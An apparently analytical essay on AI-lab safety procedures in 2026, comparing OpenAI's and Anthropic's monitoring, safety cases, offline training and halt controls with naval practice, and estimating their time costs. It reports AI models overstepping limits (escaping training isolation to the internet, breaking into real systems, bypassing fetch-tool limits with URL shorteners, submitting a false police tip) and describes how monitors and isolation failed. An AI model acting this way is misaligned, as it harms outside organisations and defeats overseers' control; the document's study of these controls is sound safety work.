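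The run already had a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the argument rested on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false, and although the second was true, detecting an escape is useful only if somebody or something then stops it. A laboratory can easily test a stop control by triggering it on a harmless run, and a naval inspector would probably have asked to see the results of such a test.

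OpenAI stopped the affected run. It also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences again to look for further gaps. The company wrote that it decided on this wider pause "subsequently", so some of the other work may have stopped later than 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the run that had escaped and planned to start a new one with improved alignment.

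Before the September incident, some training had used filtered routes to the outside world. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what OpenAI calls an offline world, which it has since built for training and evaluation. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the barriers, and they found further ways past the isolation, including new paths to the internet. Human testers might have needed much longer to find these, so AI may have sped up this safety inspection. The findings also suggest that even after the August improvements, the isolation had more weaknesses than the one the research model found.

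### The September guidelines

OpenAI published its guidelines for frontier training on 28 September, three days before training resumed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. That reason amounts to premise A3, the need for a settled technology. OpenAI responded by writing the best document it could and expecting to revise it.

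According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues AI training safety guidelines"), a safety case has to cover the model's alignment training, isolation and monitoring. For alignment, automated tools and people review the training data, and AI agents look for flawed exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour during them. For isolation, the company keeps attacking its own defences and preserves tamper-proof records of what its agents do. For monitoring, the system pauses the run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by its deadline.

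To get a run approved, the team writes a safety case. Someone outside the team then writes a dissenting report that challenges the argument and gives a separate view of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. A named senior leader is responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and performance reviews take this into account. The company should also have a plan ready for pausing every run that relied on a safety argument if someone later finds a problem that undermines it, such as a new security flaw.

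Most of this resembles naval practice, including prior approval, permanent records and a responsible individual, which Rickover insisted on. The main omission is operator qualification. Bu describes no equivalent of the Navy's courses and examinations, although the staff on call in June had made the kind of judgement the Navy trains operators to make.

Separate vetoes are better than a majority vote because a research executive who wants the run to proceed cannot outvote a worried head of safety. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model. SUBSAFE gives its technical authority similar power over a submarine's schedule, but a third office then audits the result. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors and an internal oversight body, such as its Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety case but give neither a veto.

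The procedure applies to each frontier run but not to ordinary experiments, so it fits Claim B. A large run probably lasts for weeks, and a team could write much of its safety case while preparing the data. The dissenting report is harder to overlap with other work because its author needs something to criticise. If the reviewer needed a week and the team needed two more days to reply, those nine days would be significant for one run but would not delay the thousands of small experiments around it. Reviews could queue up if the company wanted to start several large runs at once and had only one head of safety.

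At the time of publication, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. The word "should" in them describes an intention, and some runs since October may not have gone through every step.

### The November rules

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's rules into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development", 2026) adds that training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a research workload to stop, and the model's output should then end within 35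 seconds.

| Rule | Work it covers | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (August) | Training and evaluations with tools, for models at or above Sol's level; all tool use by Astra | Watch, investigate and raise alerts | Decide within 30 minutes whether to pause |
| Safety case (September) | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Check training data and search for flaws | Write the case, criticise it, then approve or veto |
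| Unanswered alerts (September) | Runs with an urgent alert | Pause the run after the deadline | Acknowledge the alert in time |
| Offline training (November) | Frontier training | Test the isolation; stop the work if a model reaches the internet | Design and repair the isolation |
| Central halt (November) | Research workloads | End the output within 35 seconds | Give the order |
| Stage reviews (November) | A model's move to staff use or public release | Run many of the tests | Judge the results |

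The 35 seconds are measured from the order to stop. In the slowest case the August targets allow, half an hour passes before the alert and another half hour before staff decide, so the halt takes about 1 per cent of the total time. Any further improvement has to come from faster detection or faster decisions. OpenAI has automated the decision where the condition is simple, such as when a model in an offline environment tries to reach the internet, which it has no legitimate reason to do. People still decide whether to stop a model when the evidence is harder to interpret, such as strange reasoning or an unexpected file.

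This division of labour suggests how a laboratory can keep formal procedures fast. Machines handle the frequent steps, such as watching every token and stopping a run that crosses a clear limit, leaving people to handle rare ones such as approving a large run. The naval program also used automatic shutdown, but it could not have hired an inspector to watch every valve every second. A laboratory needs only computing power to run more copies of a software monitor.

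The review before staff use may slow research more than any other new rule, because the people developing the next model can't use the newest one until the review is finished. OpenAI had good reason to accept this delay, since the long-running model's failures in July appeared during staff use, but the delay will slow research more if AI takes over more of the work.

### Releases and scores after the pauses

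OpenAI's releases continued with no visible gap. The company's *Safety* page lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, six days after training resumed. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October and GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November.

Capability scores did not slump either. GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 169 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 on 9 November, and Epoch reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI's best score rose by about five points in about eleven weeks. The record had previously been rising by about 14 points a year, or about three points every eleven weeks.

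The two pauses together lasted at most 25 days, about a fifth of the 120 days between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident and its November account. The scores should have suffered if progress had depended entirely on the paused work, but OpenAI never stopped all its research. People could analyse old results, write code and run smaller experiments while the largest jobs were paused, much as Los Alamos scientists turned to other work during the stand-down.

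These figures are weak evidence that the pauses did little to slow progress. A model released in October may have finished most of its training before 20 September, so the delay could appear in a model due next spring. The held-back run is a bigger problem, because if OpenAI would have used it to train a much stronger model by November, holding it back delayed progress that no index can measure. The difference between five points and the expected three is also small enough that it could be random variation between two releases.

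Even so, the outcome was better for OpenAI than premise A4 implies. OpenAI slowed parts of its research while Anthropic, its closest rival, declined to pause, and three months later the two were level on this index. However, Anthropic's work was also disrupted, by escapes from its own test environments. Two short pauses also cannot show what would happen to a company that worked 20 per cent slower every month.

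Competitive pressure led OpenAI to propose thresholds that would also bind its rivals. Coordinating a slowdown carries legal risk, however. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A company that adopts strict rules alone avoids that legal risk, but it could lose business to rivals that don't adopt them.

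### Doubts about the new rules

None of the rules existed in its present form before July, and OpenAI wrote each one after something went wrong. The August security work followed the break-in, and the offline environment followed the September escape. This fits Mowshowitz's description of patching. But SUBSAFE also followed a disaster, and the Navy used it to demand evidence about every part that keeps water out, not only the type of joint that had probably failed. OpenAI's requirement for a safety case is similarly broad. Its ban on internet access during training is narrower but probably more reliable.

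Most of the evidence about the rules comes from OpenAI. For the Hugging Face investigation, the company brought in CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and worked with two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which planned to publish an independent report. But readers have to rely largely on the company's word for the 20 per cent figure, the 35-second halt and the progress of the September guidelines. The September shutdown is a reason to be especially careful with the 35-second figure, since a documented stop control can still fail when someone needs it.

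OpenAI has also been slow to tell the people affected. According to TechSpot, one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Under the September guidelines, the company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after an investigation.

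Automated monitoring also has a technical weakness, because it depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it acts. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the chain of thought in Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, a problem whose cause Korbak had worked to identify. OpenAI's system also examines internal activity and the actions themselves, so it would still have other evidence if the reasoning became useless. But a rule that relies on automated monitoring to keep formal procedures fast becomes weaker as that monitoring becomes less reliable, and the laboratory might then have to choose between slower human review and greater risk.

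Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after the company fired them. All three had worked on safety, and Wang had helped lead the program on safety cases. They argued that the abrupt dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which contacts with outside experts the company still allowed. They suggested that people might now be fired for conduct that had been normal a month earlier. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press.

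If their account of the mood is right, it matters a lot for the September guidelines. A dissenting report requires an employee to tell senior colleagues in writing that an expensive run may be unsafe. The veto holders depend on that report for objections that the training team missed or preferred not to raise. An employee who fears dismissal can satisfy the rule with a mild report that makes the file look complete.

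## Anthropic's evaluation incidents: which operations are dangerous?

OpenAI's vetoes and dissenting reports apply only to runs that the company has already classed as risky. They depend on premise B2, that people can identify dangerous operations in advance, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a hard test of that premise. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with access to its models' files, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

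### Break-ins during hacking tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking evaluations. Staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from tests in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner built all the tests involved. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

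Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The search was thorough, but it came months too late to prevent the incidents. Anyone sorting these tests by risk beforehand would have read that they were offline and probably rated them safe.

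In September Anthropic judged that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary tasks

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic described milder misbehaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tasks in its detailed examples were unrelated to hacking. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection.

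Claude did four kinds of things that its developers had not intended. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, gained access to data that required a fee or an access token, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

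Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. Syzov (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents") that staff found the cases during a review of the models' activity that began in July. Anthropic gave examples from the cases it had identified so far, not a count of incidents, so the four categories don't show how often Claude behaves this way.

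Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. That judgment seems reasonable for the examples Anthropic gave, but outsiders can hardly check it, because the company withheld names and details to protect the organisations involved.

Instructions that specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures. In August Anthropic had already asked outside partners to do this in hacking tests. It told them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false. Partners should also confirm that a task is solvable, because a model that cannot succeed by the intended route often looks for another. These are written procedures for the model, and they probably take a few minutes per test. They help less in everyday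 work, where people often give vague instructions.

### The Philadelphia tip

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. On 18 July 2026 it was working through randomly selected web pages, inventing an example task for each and performing it. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Claude filled in the site's form, saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

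The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from*, 2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The delay was 81 days, but it is unclear how much of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. The police complained that they had waited months for the news (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip About*, 2026).

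The tip did little harm, so it does not meet the definition of a high-consequence operation. But a spam filter did more to prevent harm than anything Anthropic had planned. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted investigators' time or thrown suspicion on an innocent person. Nobody could have ranked the task by its likely consequences, because the pages were random and the next one might have belonged to a hospital or a court.

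### The suspension

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Syzov reports that access was to stay off until the company was confident it could monitor and control its agents. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA hasta poder garantizar el* (2026) gives a stronger condition, that the company be able to guarantee control. Anthropic set no date for restoring access, and it is unclear whether the company has since restored it.

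How much such measures would hinder research is also unknown, but the company's earlier interruptions give some idea of what they involve. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. New environments had been arriving faster than staff could check them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults and reinstated them only after repairs.

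After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, though some environments still needed manual review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments.

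Because of these pauses, OpenAI's rival wasn't working at full speed while OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI's success in keeping up is therefore weaker evidence about premise A4 than it first seemed.

The October suspension was probably less disruptive than a training pause, since it applied only to evaluations. Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 a month later, although it may have finished much of the testing before the suspension. The company mainly lost tests of web search and computer use. According to Syzov, Anthropic considers its alignment training still insufficient for those skills, so it gave up some live testing where it had the most to learn.

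### Testing for an unknown hazard

Staff at a nuclear facility can estimate much of the hazard from an inventory of radioactive material before work begins, as they do when assigning the Department of Energy's hazard categories. An AI laboratory often runs an evaluation to find out whether a model is dangerous, so it has to choose its precautions before it knows which ones it needs.

Nuclear engineers face a mild version of this problem when they load a new reactor core. They know only roughly how much fuel will sustain a chain reaction, so they add it in steps, with a neutron source in place, and count neutrons after each step. As the core approaches the critical point, the count rises more steeply and its inverse falls towards zero. If the count doubles between 10 and 20 fuel elements, the inverse has halved, and a straight line through the two points reaches zero at 30. The engineers would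 then add only a few elements before measuring again. AI researchers can also proceed in steps, but they have no measurement that falls predictably to zero as a model nears a dangerous ability.

Short trials can reveal a common failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

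At that rate, and if runs are independent, a closely watched trial of five runs would have missed the problem 31 per cent of the time, and a trial of ten runs about 10 per cent. A brief trial would therefore have been worthwhile. By contrast, Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The two rates come from different models and tasks and are for different kinds of misconduct. But any trial small enough to be practical would probably have missed a failure as rare as one in 47,000.

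### Three ways to classify the work

A laboratory could sort its experiments by the model's capability, by its access to tools and networks, or by the stage of development. One experiment to compare with the Philadelphia task would be changing one setting, training a small model for two hours on a computer with no outside connection, and checking whether its score has improved.

| Basis for sorting | The Philadelphia task | The small offline experiment |
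|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Low risk, because the model was small and old | Low risk |
| Tools and networks | Needs approval, because the model could submit forms on live websites | Low risk, if someone has tested the isolation |
| Stage of development | Low risk, because the model was already on sale | Same class as other early research |

A model's capability affects how much damage it could do. A weak model is unlikely to break into a well-defended company, but it may still send a foolish tip, because filling in a form takes very little ability. A capability threshold would miss that harm. OpenAI's monitoring rule, which starts at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, would have exempted a model as weak as Haiku 4.5. A threshold also covers harmless work, such as giving the newest model a hundred algebra problems with no tools.

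Earlier test results would not have flagged Haiku 4.5 as a risk either. The Jerusalem Post reports that it had a perfect score on Anthropic's tests for agentic misalignment, which place a model in a simulated company and check for blackmail and similar misconduct. Opus 4, an older model, had misbehaved in up to 96 per cent of the scenarios. Haiku's score was reassuring about blackmail, but it had little bearing on whether the model would submit a form it should have left alone.

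Sorting by stage leaves the least room for argument, since everyone knows whether a model is on sale. OpenAI's November reviews use stages, which suit decisions such as whether to let staff use a new model. But Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for nine months when it sent the tip, so any pre-release review was long over. The research stage includes the two-hour experiment, the largest training runs, and hacking tests of unreleased models, such as those that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Rules strict enough for the hacking tests would be absurdly strict for the two-hour experiment.

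Classifying operations by the model's access gives the right result in both examples, but only if the laboratory goes by the access the model actually has. The four break-ins happened in tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and, before the main runs, to have the model look for a way out of the test environment under close supervision.

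Access is also hard to grade, because even fetching a web page sends a request to somebody's server, and the request can carry information. A laboratory might want to exempt models that can only read web pages, so that a test in which a model looks up a weather forecast needs no approval, but the exemption would also cover models that can send information this way. Claude's use of URL shorteners shows how a model can extend what even a limited reading tool can do.

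A model's access also doesn't show what it is learning. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn high scores by cheating. In later tests, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, with another AI model simulating the results of every action. It was also willing to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A laboratory that looked only at access would rate this experiment low risk because the tests had no real targets. That rating would be fair for what the model could do during the tests, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how carefully to guard the model afterwards.

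Sorting operations first by verified access and then by capability would handle most of these cases. A model with no way to reach outside systems could run without approval, though a stronger model would need stronger isolation. Any model with a live connection would need approval. This would be a quick check for a weak model limited to a fixed list of sites, and a longer review for a strong model.

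### One restriction for every evaluation

Anthropic first tried to restrict evaluations by subject. In August it took hacking tests, which had produced all the serious incidents, offline by default, with staff to consider exceptions individually. Less than six weeks later, after finding misbehaviour in searches and form-filling, the company took every internal evaluation offline.

A blanket restriction may take less work than classifying every experiment. Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 evaluations a week and 100 of them need the live internet. If a reviewer spends five minutes classifying each evaluation, the work takes about 417 hours a week, or more than ten full-time jobs. If reviewers wrongly clear one in a thousand, they make five such mistakes a week. If the laboratory instead blocks internet access by default and spends an hour reviewing each of the 100 requests for an exception,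 the reviews take 100 hours a week, and the other 4,900 evaluations run without waiting for review.

The blanket rule is also easier to enforce, because software can stop a run at any sign of outside traffic, as OpenAI's now does. Once some evaluations are allowed outside traffic, the software has to judge whether each connection serves the approved purpose, and a persistent model can exploit that kind of judgement.

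This reply supports a modest version of premise B2. A laboratory doesn't have to foresee which evaluation will go wrong if it can remove a condition that most of the harmful ones share. Without live tests, however, it loses the information they would have produced. Researchers can build a copy of a police website whose form sends nothing to the police, much as the Navy trains sailors on mock-ups. But a model may behave differently if it believes that nothing around it is real, and Anthropic suspects that such a belief contributed to the break-ins. Customers also use Claude on the live web, and if live tests were permanently banned, they would discover some failures that the laboratory had missed. The laboratory would therefore still need a way to approve a few closely watched exceptions.

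## How much time formality costs: a worked calculation

Claims A and B disagree partly about quantities, and some simple arithmetic shows which ones matter. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time without formality. Let *f* be the share of that time spent on work that will come under formal rules, and *s* the factor by which the rules lengthen that work. The rest of the project takes as long as before, so the total becomes:

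(1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*

The values of *f* and *s* here are illustrative, not measurements. If the rules cover 2 per cent of the work (*f* = 0.02) and make it take five times as long (*s* = 5), the project takes 0.98 + 0.10 = 1.08 times its original time, or 8 per cent longer. If they cover 50 per cent of the work, it takes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 times as long. The extra time, as a fraction of the original, is *f* × (*s* − 1).

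| Share of work under formality | Rules double its length | Five times as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% extra | 8% extra | 18% extra |
| 10% | 10% extra | 40% extra | 90% extra |
| 50% | 50% extra | 200% extra | 450% extra |

Claim A fits a laboratory in the bottom row, and Claim B fits one in the top row. A light rule applied to a lot of work can add as much time as a heavy rule applied to a little. For example, if a laboratory has no spare chips, a 20 per cent monitoring burden like OpenAI's makes *s* about 1.2, and applying it to 40 per cent of the work adds the same 8 per cent. Chips can run short; in September, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to preserve computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

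Computer engineers use similar arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a whole process gets when one part speeds up. The parts that have not sped up limit the overall gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the law to the company, where human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing most of the code.

So an 8 per cent burden may grow as AI speeds up research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Suppose AI makes all ordinary work four times as fast but people still need as long as before for the formal work. The project then takes 0.98 ÷ 4 + 0.10 = 0.345. Without formality it would have taken 0.25, so the same rules now make it 38 per cent longer.

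### The critical path

A laboratory that measured *f* by counting experiments or staff hours could be badly misled, because the delay depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the earliest finishing date.

Suppose 100 people spend 100 days developing a model. Four engineers spend five of those days preparing to launch the main training run, and nobody can begin the later steps until it starts. Their preparation takes 20 of the project's 10,000 person-days, or 0.2 per cent. If formality makes preparation take five times as long, the formula gives a delay of only 0.8 per cent. But the five days are 5 per cent of the critical path, so extending them to 25 makes the project take 120 days, a true delay of 20 per cent. The company does not lose 20 days of everyone's work, because the other 96 people can do something else while they wait.

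The safety case that OpenAI now wants for each frontier reinforcement learning run is a step of this kind. Such runs are rare, which gives some support to premise B3, that dangerous operations are a small share of the work. But their rarity is not enough to show that the rules will cause little delay.

Formal work off the critical path may cause no delay. Suppose security staff take four days to inspect the isolated computers while their colleagues spend 30 days preparing the training data. If formality makes the inspection take five times as long, it still finishes in 20 days, before the data is ready. At ten times as long, it takes 40 days and delays the project by ten. A laboratory can save time by starting formal work early. If the four engineers could do 15 of their 20 extra days of preparation while others worked on the data, the model would be five days late instead of 20.

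### Queues for review

Formal work also takes longer when people have to wait for a reviewer. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in order, and review times also vary at random. If the reviewer can complete *m* reviews a week and researchers submit *a*, the average time from submission to decision is 1 ÷ (*m* − *a*) weeks, provided *a* is smaller than *m*. The table uses an illustrative *m* of ten.

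| Submitted per week | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks |

The average review takes half a working day in every row. The rest of the time to a decision is waiting, which happens because requests sometimes arrive in bunches and the reviewer cannot save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one. The ten-week figure is a long-run average that a laboratory starting with an empty queue would take years to reach. After the first year, a decision would take between two and three weeks on average. At 12 submissions a week there is no long-run average, because the backlog grows by about two submissions every week.

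The slowdown formula uses a fixed *s*, but in practice *s* rises with *f*, because covering more work puts more requests in the same reviewer's queue. Suppose each formal operation takes a week without review, and five such operations a week make up 5 per cent of the critical path. Review adds 0.2 weeks to each, so *s* is 1.2 and the project takes 1 per cent longer. If managers then extend the rule to almost twice as many operations, so that *f* is 9.9 per cent and the reviewer receives 9.9 requests a week, *s* eventually reaches 11 and the project takes about twice as long. A rule that worked well for years could therefore become intolerable after a seemingly modest extension.

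Applying the rule to thousands of experiments also creates a staffing problem. If each reviewer completes ten reviews a week, a laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a week would need more than 100 reviewers. Sharing one queue among them would keep waits short, because random bursts of requests even out across a large group. But the laboratory would have to find more than 100 people able to judge frontier research and have them review experiments instead of doing research themselves.

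Even a short wait for approval can roughly halve the pace of some experiments. A researcher who runs one experiment each night and reads the result each morning can complete five a week. If approval takes a full working day, each experiment starts a night late and the researcher completes two or three a week.

The company that He and colleagues studied had this problem with code review: submissions grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If it had started with five submissions a week and the capacity to review ten, it would have ended with 15.5 submissions and the capacity to review 15, and the queue would have grown without limit. The company avoided this by letting more changes skip human review, but among the changes that people did review, those written by AI still took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from first human review to acceptance. *Level Up!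 AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers can become tired and skim or skip their reviews, and mentions a software company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code.

### Automated review and sampling

Automated review shortens the queue by reducing the number of cases that reach a person. Suppose a laboratory submits 200 experiments a week and software refers 3 per cent of them, or six, to the one reviewer. A decision then takes a quarter of a week on average. If the software refers 4.9 per cent, or 9.8 cases, the average rises to five weeks. The team could clear the backlog by slightly loosening the software's criteria for referral.

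The number of problems the software would miss is harder to estimate. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this is a good result for an additional check. It is much weaker evidence for replacing the engineers, because the test did not cover bugs that people had caught and the software might have missed.

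Another option is to examine a sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them, without help from AI, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. If nobody can, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until somebody understands it.

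If a share *p* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The number of audits need not grow with AI's output, because these figures are the same for a thousand experiments or a million. However, random sampling is likely to miss rare problems. If one experiment in 10,000 is dangerous, 90 audits have less than a 1 per cent chance of including a dangerous one. The audits also take place after the work, so they cannot replace prior approval for operations that could cause irreversible harm.

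### Stoppages and the break-even condition

Formality can also save time by preventing stoppages. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 directly took at most 25 days of research time, since only part of the work stopped. The largest planned run also stayed on hold after the August pause, and on 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

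The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. Losing all 25 days would have used up roughly a quarter of a lead that size. Epoch AI, using a different measure, puts the average gap since January at four months, and 25 days would be about a fifth of that. If the pauses had delayed only 40 per cent of the work on the critical path, an illustrative figure, the loss would have been ten days.

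Standing rules, unlike a pause, keep reducing the lead. With *s* at 5, a 93-day lead over a rival that did not slow down would last about three years if *f* were 2 per cent, but less than five months if *f* were 50 per cent.

Over a year's worth of research, formality saves time overall if:

365 × *f* × (*s* − 1) < *n* × *d*

Here *n* is the number of stoppages that the rules prevent, minus any they cause through false alarms, and *d* is the average number of days each would have taken from the critical path. The rules break even when the two sides are equal. With *f* at 2 per cent and *s* at 5, the left side is 29 days, so preventing both of OpenAI's pauses would have saved slightly less time than the rules took, even if all 25 days had been lost.

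Lighter or narrower rules pass the test more easily. If they would have prevented half of the 25 days, they could lengthen research by up to 3.4 per cent before they took more time than they saved. Rules covering 2 per cent of the critical path could therefore make the covered work take up to 2.7 times as long.

However, one unusually bad year is a poor basis for estimating *n*. A laboratory that expected such pauses only once every five years would need much lighter rules to break even.

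### Costs and benefits outside the calculation

The formula covers only the time taken by experiments that researchers run. It omits the discoveries lost when a form or a wait deters them from trying an idea. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue, so another idea would probably replace a dropped one. But the replacement might not be as good. Unusual ideas are often the hardest to justify in writing, and a few of them may be worth more than hundreds of routine experiments.

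Researchers who dislike the approvals may also leave for a rival, a risk Raemon raised about pauses. Lax rules can drive people away too. Siddiqui mentions resignations among the events that preceded OpenAI's more cautious stance in September. A laboratory could therefore lose staff however it set *f* and *s*.

The calculation's largest omission is harm to outsiders. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If each organisation spent five working days investigating, an illustrative figure, that would add up to more than 500 days of work by outsiders, none of which is included in the 25 days. A company that adopted only the rules that saved its own time would therefore adopt too few. Days of research would be the wrong unit for an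 accident that killed people or released a model nobody could recall, and rules that fell far short of breaking even could still be worth having.
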